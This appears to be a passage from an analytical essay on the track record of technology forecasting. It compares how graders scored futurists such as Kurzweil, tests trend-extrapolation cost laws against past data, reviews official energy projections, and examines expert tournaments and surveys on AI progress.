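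Spicer also points to a rival analysis by Dan Luu, a software engineer who thinks Karnofsky repeatedly scored forecasts too generously. Luu would count a near miss as a miss. He also found passages in Arb's data that he didn't consider predictions. In one, Asimov or one of his peers only asked whether computers might make professional sport too predictable to be interesting, and Arb's scorers marked it "unambiguously right".

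For his own study, Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid picking people who had done unusually well or badly. He graded their predictions as written, and counted a prediction with several parts as correct only if every part was right. Kurzweil got 4 out of 59 right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3%, and the business author Patrick Dixon did best with 10%. Several others made predictions that were too vague to score.

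### Five grades for one futurist

Graders have disagreed widely about Kurzweil's predictions. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019 and later years. He later graded 108 of its predictions for 2009 himself. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he rated 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", a combined 94%.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, asked volunteers to check Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil* explains that he divided them into 172 statements and gave each volunteer the list in a random order. Nine volunteers rated as many statements as they could on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Their verdicts were about evenly divided between right and wrong. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, Armstrong called that pretty good for a ten-year forecast.

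He then repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and the results were much worse. By Karnofsky's account, 52% of the ratings were flatly "false", and negative ratings outnumbered positive ones by almost three to one. Both sets of predictions came from the same book by Kurzweil, and the volunteers rated them on the same scale, so this is fairly good evidence that doubling the horizon from ten years to twenty made his predictions less accurate.

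| Grader | Predictions | What counts as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 for 2009 | Entirely or essentially correct | 94% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | True or weakly true | About 50% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | True or weakly true | About 24% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | Average rating closest to "true" | 3% |
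| Luu | 59 for various dates up to 2019 | Every part true as written | 7% |

Luu got the 3% by averaging the ratings for each statement, which left only three of the 105 closest to "true". He objected to adding up all the ratings because the volunteers had skipped many statements, so some statements counted more than others. That objection is reasonable, but averaging has its own bias. A few doubters can pull a statement's average towards the middle, so it comes out as "true" only if nearly everyone agrees. For the same reason, only 32 statements, or 30%, came out closest to "false", compared with 52% of the individual ratings. Quoting the 3% without the 30% therefore makes Kurzweil's predictions look worse than the volunteers rated them.

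Luu's 7% score for Kurzweil depends heavily on the rule that a prediction is correct only if every part of it is true. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this false because only the part about book-sized computers had come true. If a prediction has four independent parts and each has a 70% chance, all four will be right only 24% of the time. The rule is fair if the parts describe a single future that depends on all of them. But it makes Kurzweil's score hard to compare with Asimov's, because Arb graded Asimov's predictions with a separate category for near misses.

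Luu also tried to work out why some people predicted better than others. He thought the weak futurists applied one or two big ideas, such as ever-accelerating progress, to subjects they knew only superficially, and rarely examined their mistakes. He contrasted them with the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his nine predictions right, and with Microsoft executives of the 1990s, who correctly predicted in internal memos much of how the internet would develop. Yegge and the executives knew their subject in detail and were harsh about their own errors.

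This is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the grades. Luu acknowledged that he picked the successful predictors from memory, and most of Yegge's predictions looked only five to ten years ahead, which is easier. Luu's most accurate predictor was Bryan Caplan, the economist who criticised *The Age of Em*, who won 23 out of 23 public bets. Caplan mostly bets against other people's dramatic claims. That is a good way to be right, but it can't produce a description of a transformed society, because someone who always bets against big changes will miss the ones that happen.

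### One prediction under three rules

Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2019 computers would make their own art and music, and that these "virtual artists" would emerge in all fields of the arts. A grader could apply any of the rules above to this forecast.

**Every part must be true by the deadline.** Luu marked the prediction false. He acknowledged that it might be technically true, but thought the world of 2019 was not even close to what Kurzweil had in mind.

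**A working system must exist by the deadline.** By this standard, which Kott and Perconti used for weapons, the prediction does well. Software was composing music before 2019, and in 2018 an auction house sold a portrait generated by an AI program. A grader might lower the rating to "mostly true" because of the words "all fields".

**The event must happen within 30% of the horizon.** The forecast looked 20 years ahead, so the window is 2013 to 2025. Programs that generate pictures, songs and stories on request spread to millions of users from 2022 onwards, which makes the prediction a success. But a program called AARON was already making drawings in the 1970s. A grader who counted AARON as the first virtual artist would have to mark the forecast a failure, for the same reason that RAND's panel failed on the bazooka.

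Each of these verdicts can be reasonable, depending on what the reader wants to know. Luu's rule suits a reader asking whether the world of 2019 looked as Kurzweil described. Someone deciding which research to fund might care more whether a working system existed. A delay of a few years hardly matters to a reader who mainly wants to know whether Kurzweil had spotted a real trend.

The grader chose the 30% margin. Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 8% of the time with a 10% margin, 33% with a 50% margin, and 60% with a 100% margin. A 50% success rate would therefore be excellent with a 10% margin but worse than guessing with a 100% margin.

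### Results that hold under different rules

One of the sturdier findings is that forecasts about information technology are more accurate than forecasts about physical technology. When Kott and Perconti counted a score of 0.5 or more as correct, 95% of the information forecasts succeeded, compared with 70% of the physical ones. When they required a score above 0.5, the figures were 84% and 63%. Albright's panel used a quite different scale and found a similar gap. This finding shouldn't be relied on too much, though, because most of Kurzweil's predictions concerned computers and he still did badly under every scoring rule except his own. Forecasters seem to do well at predicting that computers will get cheaper and more capable, but less well at predicting what people will do with them.

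Forecasters also tend to expect things too soon. Mullins concluded that long-range forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, but that conclusion covers only the 236 events that researchers could date. The other 187 had not happened as predicted by the time of the study. If about half of the dated events came later than predicted, then roughly seven in ten forecasts were too early. A few of the 187 predicted that an existing condition would last, so they cannot be called early, but it would take many more such forecasts to remove the bias. Karnofsky likewise judged Kurzweil's predictions too aggressive, though he was more generous to him than Luu was.

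*Futurism's Track Record*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports its author's impression that futurists were much better than educated opinion at judging what would become technically possible. But it adds that they showed little ability to predict the social consequences or which inventions would become popular. The essay offers no count of hits and misses to support this.

Arb's data allow a rough test, because its researchers separated predictions about what technology could do from those about its effects on the economy or culture. Across the three authors, 110 of 216 predictions about technology alone were right, or 51%. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 173 predictions about its effects, of which 61 were right, or 35%. All three authors did better on technology alone than on its effects, with Asimov at 73% and 32%, Clarke at 51% and 40%, and Heinlein at 41% and 19%. If ambiguous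 predictions count as misses, the overall gap narrows to 42% against 31%.

Arb's comparison does not control for difficulty, and Clarke supplied most of the predictions. But one would expect a gap in this direction, since a claim about a technology's effects usually requires both that the technology work and that people respond in a particular way. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most of their text by speaking to a computer. Speech recognition was too poor for that in 2009, and although it has since become very good, most office workers still type.

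## Trend extrapolation tested on past data

Forecasts that extended numerical trends did best in Mullins's study, though it could not show that the method was the reason. A hindcast tests the method itself. A researcher takes a series of old data, hides everything after a certain year, applies a fixed rule to the rest and measures how far the result is from what followed. She repeats this for other cutoff years and many other series. No grader has to interpret vague wording, and nobody can leave out the forecasts that went badly, because the rule produces all of them. But the researcher still chooses the series, and she chooses the rule knowing what happened.

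### A trend with accumulating shocks

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) starts from a more general version, in which the cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, and that percentage differs by technology. In the paper's data, the cost of transistors fell by about 39% a year, solar panels by about 10% and American milk by 2%.

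They wrote the law as

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year *t*, which turns a constant percentage change into a constant step. The drift μ is the average step, which is negative if the cost is falling. The last term, nₜ, is that year's random shock, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *K*. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Each year's cost starts from the previous year's, so shocks accumulate. If a shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive, the model predicts that prices will resume falling from the higher level, without first returning to the old trend line.

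To forecast the cost τ years ahead, the forecaster averages the last *m* yearly changes and adds that average to the latest value τ times. The variance of the error is then

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the brackets comes from the τ future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the trend. An average of *m* changes has a variance of K²/m, and repeating the same error in each of the τ years multiplies that variance by τ².

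Farmer and Lafond made two corrections. The forecaster also has to estimate *K* from the same few changes, which multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3). And a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another one, so they let a fraction θ of each shock carry over into the next year. The brackets then become

[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

When θ is zero, this is the original formula. The table is for a solar panel that costs $1 today. It uses ten past changes and the values for solar panels, which are a yearly fall of about 10% and a *K* of 0.15. The ranges include the correction for θ, using Farmer and Lafond's preferred value of 0.63, and are calculated as if *K* were known.

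| Horizon | τ + τ²/m | With θ = 0.63 | Central forecast | Two-in-three range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 | 1.1 | 90 cents | 77 cents to $1.06 |
| 10 years | 20 | 35 | 37 cents | 15 to 90 cents |
| 20 years | 60 | 108 | 14 cents | 3 to 64 cents |

Doubling the horizon from 10 to 20 years triples the variance. At 10 years, future shocks and the misjudged trend contribute equally. At 20 years, the misjudged trend contributes 40 of the 60 units. A record of 40 past changes would reduce the total to 30. Records this long are rare for AI. Some of the trends that forecasters extend, such as the length of task that AI systems complete in tests by the research group METR, cover less than a decade.

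### What the hindcast found

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on 53 technologies. They based each forecast on only five past changes and made every forecast the data allowed up to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in all. Many of these overlap and so amount to far fewer independent tests, which the researchers accounted for using simulated data.

The errors grew with the horizon almost exactly as the corrected formula predicted, partly because Farmer and Lafond had chosen a θ of 0.63 to match those errors. Their estimates for individual technologies average only 0.25, and with no carry-over at all, the formula predicts squared errors about half as large as the real ones. But adjusting one number could not by itself have made the predicted growth match the real growth over 20 different horizons. The hindcast is therefore stronger evidence for the predicted growth of the errors than for their exact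 size.

The choice of technologies is a bigger worry. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear power, crude oil and corn. A forecaster at the time could not have done this, since nobody knew which costs would keep falling. So the results apply to technologies that did improve, and a forecaster can't use them to judge whether a new technology will improve too. Even among the remaining 53, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast when the forecast looked more than about 11 years ahead, though few of the series were long enough to test this.

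Faster trends were also less predictable. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half in an average year, and its *K* was 0.83, so even a one-year forecast made from ten past changes would typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.4. This is a reason to put wide ranges on any forecast that extends a very fast trend.

### Competing cost laws

Forecasters can also predict cost from cumulative production instead of from the date. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of aircraft falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles, which people often attribute to manufacturers learning by doing. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared Wright's law, Moore's law and four others by testing how well each would have predicted the known costs of 62 technologies, using 10 to 39 years of data for each technology.

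Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between laws, so a forecaster gains little by improving the formula. The two laws performed similarly because production tended to grow exponentially, and when it does, they give the same forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirmed that when one law was wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

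It is therefore hard to tell from the data whether increased production causes costs to fall, which matters if someone plans to change production. For example, a government subsidy that raises production of a technology would make it cheaper sooner under Wright's law but not under Moore's law.

The law that performed worst combined the other two, making cost depend on both time and production. It fitted the old data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The World3 model was refitted by adjusting 35 parameters, so it too could fit past data well and still forecast badly.

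Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 a year. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error is a factor of two after 11 years and about five after 21, even for a technology with a long and fairly steady record.

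### Experts against simple models

Experts know things that past prices don't show, such as which designs are about to leave the laboratory. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested whether this knowledge improves forecasts. They collected experts' earlier estimates of future costs for six energy technologies, and made their own forecasts with four simple models, versions of Wright's and Moore's laws, using only data from before each forecast. They then compared both sets with the actual costs in 2019, at most ten years later.

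The models' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, reports that the models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models', so the experts were apparently too confident as well as less accurate.

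Both groups expected costs in 2019 to be higher than they were for five of the six technologies. Six technologies are too few to show that forecasters tend to underestimate progress. If each had an independent 50% chance of costing less than forecast, at least five of the six would do so 11% of the time. The outcomes also weren't independent, because government policies were supporting several of the technologies at once. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts over long horizons slightly underestimated costs, and they note that for decades experts forecast American nuclear power at about a third of its eventual cost.

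Extrapolating costs requires a price history, which a new technology lacks. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues instead asked experts how complex a design was and how much each installation had to differ from the last, then borrowed learning rates from older technologies with similar answers. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. Three technologies is a small sample, and wide ranges easily overlap with actual costs, but it seems sensible to ask experts about a technology's design rather than its price.

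### Core assumptions and assumption drag

In *Forecasting* (1978), the political scientist William Ascher examined fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology in the United States. He concluded that core assumptions mattered more than method. For example, a population forecast that assumes the wrong birth rate will fail whether it comes from a large computer model or a line drawn by hand.

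Ascher also found that forecasters kept using outdated assumptions, which he called assumption drag. In the 1940s, for example, American population forecasters went on assuming low birth rates after the baby boom had begun. One cause is specialisation. An energy forecaster who takes population figures from a demographer may be using figures that are years old.

Noise is another cause, and Farmer and Lafond's model shows how serious it can be. Suppose solar prices suddenly stopped falling. After *n* years, the logarithm of the price would be 0.1 × *n* above the old trend, while ordinary shocks would have a standard deviation of 0.15 × √*n*, even without any carry-over. The gap would not reach two standard deviations until the ninth year, so a forecaster who waited for clear evidence would use an outdated assumption for most of a decade. Changing the forecast after every bad year would also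 be a mistake. Solar costs rose for a few years in the 2000s, and the industry experts who called this a temporary aberration were right.

Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019) measured how assumptions affected forecasts of German economic growth. More than 75% of the squared errors in the forecasts moved together with squared errors in the assumptions behind them. This supports Ascher, but part of the link could come from events such as financial crises that caused errors in both. They also estimated that perfect assumptions would reduce the typical error from 1.52% to 1.13%. That would remove about 45% of the squared error, leaving more than half.

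### Official energy forecasts

*What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) reviews dozens of forecasts from the 1970s of how much energy the United States would use in 2000. Actual use was at the very bottom of the range, lower than almost any forecaster had thought plausible. Nearly all of them had failed to anticipate how much more efficient the economy would become in response to the decade's oil embargoes. Their forecasts varied widely, but the variation did not reveal this shared error.

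The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has made long-range projections every year for decades, and it checks them against outcomes. *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares EIA's main projections since 1994 with what happened up to 2021. The comparison for sources of electricity starts in 2006.

| Measure | Average miss | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
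| Total energy use | 9% | 81% |
| Electricity sales | 7% | 71% |
| Energy used per dollar of economic output | 12% | 96% |
| Price of imported crude oil, after inflation | 46% | 33% |
| Electricity from coal | 49% | 98% |
| Electricity from solar | 46% | 20% |
| Electricity from wind | 29% | 16% |

Energy totals were much easier to project than prices or the mix of fuels. EIA explains that energy use changes slowly because people keep cars, appliances and factories for many years. American energy use in 2021 was within about 2% of its level in 2000, so a forecast of no change made in 2000 would have been very accurate. The average miss of 9% is therefore not evidence of skill.

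The projections for coal, solar and wind were wrong in the same direction year after year, which suggests that a persistent assumption was responsible. EIA assumes that current laws will not change and that tax credits will expire on schedule. Congress extended the wind and solar credits several times, and EIA acknowledges that its assumption made its renewable energy projections too low. EIA never claimed to forecast what Congress would do, but anyone who used the projections as forecasts was relying on an assumption that had already failed repeatedly.

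Legal rules don't explain every such error. EIA's main projections from 1998 to 2018 showed that the United States would still be a net importer of petroleum in 2020. It became a net exporter in late 2019, only a year or so after the 2018 edition came out.

Climate research may have a current example of assumption drag. An essay published by the American think tank AEI objected that almost 1,500 papers in a single year had used a scenario in which the world's population approaches 13 billion by 2100, far above current expectations. A high scenario can be useful for testing extremes, so using one is a fault only where researchers treat it as likely.

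### Where extrapolation fails

A falling cost can approach a floor. Gambhir (2021) lists material shortages and physical limits on efficiency as possible causes. Another is that part of the cost was never falling. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, by Farmer and Lafond's figures, and its price has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. Even if everything except the fuel became free, the electricity would still cost about 40% as much as before. Solar power has a milder version of this problem. If panels are half the cost of an installation and get 10% cheaper every year while the other half stays the same, after 20 years the panels cost about 88% less but the installation only about 44% less.

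Trends also change for reasons absent from the past data. In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission extended historical growth in electricity demand to the end of the century to show how many nuclear plants the country would need. Craig and colleagues recount that growth dropped to a few percent a year after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and that orders for new plants had vanished by the 1980s.

The cost trend for wind power changed direction faster. Berkeley Lab, an American research laboratory, estimated that in the late 2010s the cost of onshore wind power fell by 35% to 46% with each doubling of production, two to four times the long-term rate. A forecaster who extended the older trend in 2015 would therefore have been too pessimistic about the next five years. The lab warned readers against outdated forecasts but also called the recent pace a historical anomaly. The Clean Air Task Force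 (2023), an environmental group, later reported moderate cost increases for onshore wind and cancelled offshore projects in Britain and the United States, so a forecast made in 2020 by extending the newer trend would have been too optimistic.

A third kind of failure can occur when a trend continues but the measured quantity stops tracking what people care about. A television set from 2010 is a very different product from one made in 1960, so the price per set misses most of the improvement. The price of solar panels per watt instead overstates progress, because it leaves out the cost of storing electricity for the night, which matters more as solar power supplies more of the grid. AI benchmark scores also overstate progress if systems improve faster at the test than at the work it is meant to represent.

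Predicting how a technology will affect society is even harder than predicting its cost. Renewable energy costs fell faster than experts had forecast, but Quartz reported that adoption lagged because of politics and opposition from established energy companies. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* finds the spread of solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars particularly hard to project because it depends on non-technical factors that differ between countries. Forecasting progress across whole economies is no easier. *Technological knowledge progress* applied the cost laws to 66 developing and emerging economies and got conflicting results. Goddard's law, which uses annual production, implied that their rate of progress would double in about five years, while under Wright's law slow learning delayed the doubling by 18 years.

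Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar panels and also extrapolated the growth of solar energy, finding that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They gave this only as a rough illustration, without error estimates, and cautioned that production strays from an exponential trend more than cost does. Panels kept getting cheaper, but in 2024 solar power produced about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so the world will miss the 2027 figure by a wide margin. They contrasted their extrapolation with an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency, in which solar panels would produce 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. At recent growth rates, solar power will pass that level many years earlier.

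## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels, including those on AI

Forecasters can't extend a trend without a series of past numbers, and many claims about a future society have none. Predicting whether a country will break up or whether voters will turn against AI, for example, requires judgement. A tournament tests that judgement by asking many people the same precisely worded questions, collecting their probabilities and scoring them all after the deadline.

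### Political experts, foxes and hedgehogs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing political experts in the 1980s. The economist Harford traces the work to Tetlock's surprise that highly regarded analysts of the Cold War disagreed fundamentally about how it was going (*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, 2026). Over about twenty years, Tetlock asked nearly 300 experts to estimate the probabilities of political and economic events, mostly one to five years ahead, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

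*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports that the experts in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) beat chance, contrary to journalists' frequent summary that they did no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. But the experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields. On leadership changes, policy changes and economic indicators, they also had trouble beating a rule that predicted events at the rate they had happened in the past. Their accuracy fell as they forecast further ahead.

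Tetlock found that how experts thought predicted their accuracy better than their credentials did. Borrowing Isaiah Berlin's labels, he distinguished hedgehogs, who explain almost everything with one big idea, from foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. The foxes forecast better, and the hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions within their own specialities. *The Age of Em*, with its single starting assumption, is a very hedgehog-like book. That is a weak reason for caution, because Tetlock's finding is a correlation across many people and can't show whether a particular argument is wrong.

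### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Tetlock also asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 some longer-range questions, and by 2022 he could score their answers. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible secessions and border changes.

The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better. The "no change" rule gives every event a probability of zero. The "base rate" rule gives every event a probability equal to the frequency with which such events happened over the period, which nobody could have known beforehand.

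| Question | Horizon | Happened | No change | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders and secessions | 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
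| | 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear specialists' error at 25 years was about half that of a rule that had the benefit of hindsight. India, Pakistan and North Korea were the three countries that declared themselves nuclear powers. On average, the specialists gave them a 71% to 75% chance of doing so within 25 years, while the non-specialists gave them 51% to 54%. When the specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-specialists.

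Specialists on borders had no such advantage. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, commenting on the study, suggested that expertise helps when the causes of an event are regular but not obvious to everyone. A country needs certain materials, skills and political motives to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist can check which countries have them, but borders change for reasons that vary from case to case. Tetlock and his co-authors found this convincing in their reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024). They added that the specialists' ability to tell likely from unlikely nuclear powers hardly declined as forecasts extended from 5 to 25 years ahead, whereas on borders everyone's ability fell steeply.

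This is some of the best evidence that anyone can forecast politics 25 years ahead, but there is very little of it. Only 15 of the forecasters were nuclear specialists, and all of the successes concern three countries, two of which count twice because Tetlock asked about them in both years. He and his colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. A description of a society transformed by AI is mostly about things that change quickly, such as what the systems can do, how much money they make and who is out of work.

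Most forecasters who gave a risk of at least 10% for the first five years also raised it too little for the longer periods. For example, a 20% risk in each five-year period adds up to 67% over 25 years (1 − 0.8⁵).

In 1997 Tetlock also asked for the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat. Nuclear specialists gave 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while the other respondents gave 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had happened by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73. For the next hundred years the two groups gave similar answers, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had been more accurate would not help anyone choose between their views of the distant future.

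### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which includes Tetlock, brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. The others were superforecasters, selected for their top accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages over four months, with incentives for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They last updated their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

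By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports how much probability each group had given to what AI then achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
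| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so badly. But rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four results, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

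The experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about green technology. Enthusiasm for their own fields could explain this pattern without any special insight. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also reports that in earlier contests, with forecasts made from 2021 on, AI experts had underestimated benchmark progress even more than the other forecasters.

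Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The organisers attribute this to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The no-change rule must have failed on the AI benchmarks, so its good overall score is a poor guide to its accuracy on AI. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

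The organisers hoped to learn whose views of the distant future deserve more trust, so they compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with the risks those participants saw for humanity by 2100. The correlations were close to zero. With so few questions, luck strongly affects accuracy scores, so a modest link could have gone unnoticed. Months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments suit this subject poorly, because feedback comes slowly and near-term events that stand in for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

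### Enthusiasts forecasting a single year

People who follow AI closely did better at forecasting benchmark results. The website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so their outlook was close to that of *AI 2027*.

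| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 matches a human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
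| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers and technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

Four of the five benchmark forecasts were close or fairly close, but the near-perfect result for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median forecast after it was about 10% too high. The combined median fell between the two and almost exactly matched the outcome.

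The forecast for annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was only about half the true figure. Old data explain part of the miss. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI data that were several months old, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The rest of the miss came from growth that hardly anyone expected, since revenue rose about 4.8-fold in a year.

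Respondents expected the share of Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem to rise by about 1.5 percentage points, but it rose by less than 0.2 points. Some of those with the highest forecasts had reasoned that AI would disrupt jobs and raise fears about safety, and would therefore become a leading public worry within the year.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Forecasts for a fourth category, persuasion, could not be graded because OpenAI removed it from its framework. Forecasting a company's own ratings partly means forecasting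 what the company will decide to measure and announce.

Respondents could add ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges did contain it, which is reasonably good calibration, but for revenue only 58% did. Epoch AI suggests that people had less good data to extrapolate for real-world effects, which seems likely, since benchmark scores come out with every new model.

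Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster benchmark progress than other respondents did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A year of results therefore couldn't show which group was more accurate about the decade as a whole.

### The monthly panel and the missing mathematicians

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a more ambitious project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects monthly forecasts from computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists, as well as from superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. A single expert's forecast, even one that reports that expert's full uncertainty,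 therefore reflects only about half of the uncertainty in the field.

Some of the panel's forecasts can now be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a panel member and co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared many people's forecasts with 18 months of events. In August 2025 he had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. AI Digest's respondents, a self-selected group of enthusiasts forecasting months earlier, had expected 40% by the end of 2025. On this benchmark, at least, they were more accurate than the carefully chosen panel.

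Forecasters missed the progress in mathematics by the widest margin. The research project AI Impacts regularly surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the 2024 round. Todd reports that the respondents' median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. An American institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date.

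A median of 2054 can still leave some probability for 2026. To produce the median, the organisers ask each researcher for a few pairs of years and probabilities, fit a curve to each set of answers and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. The probability for the first two years therefore depends partly on the curve the analysts chose. It can hardly have been high, though, and other groups did little better. Todd, who is more bullish than most, gave such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. That forecast looks more sensible, but it is for a much later date.

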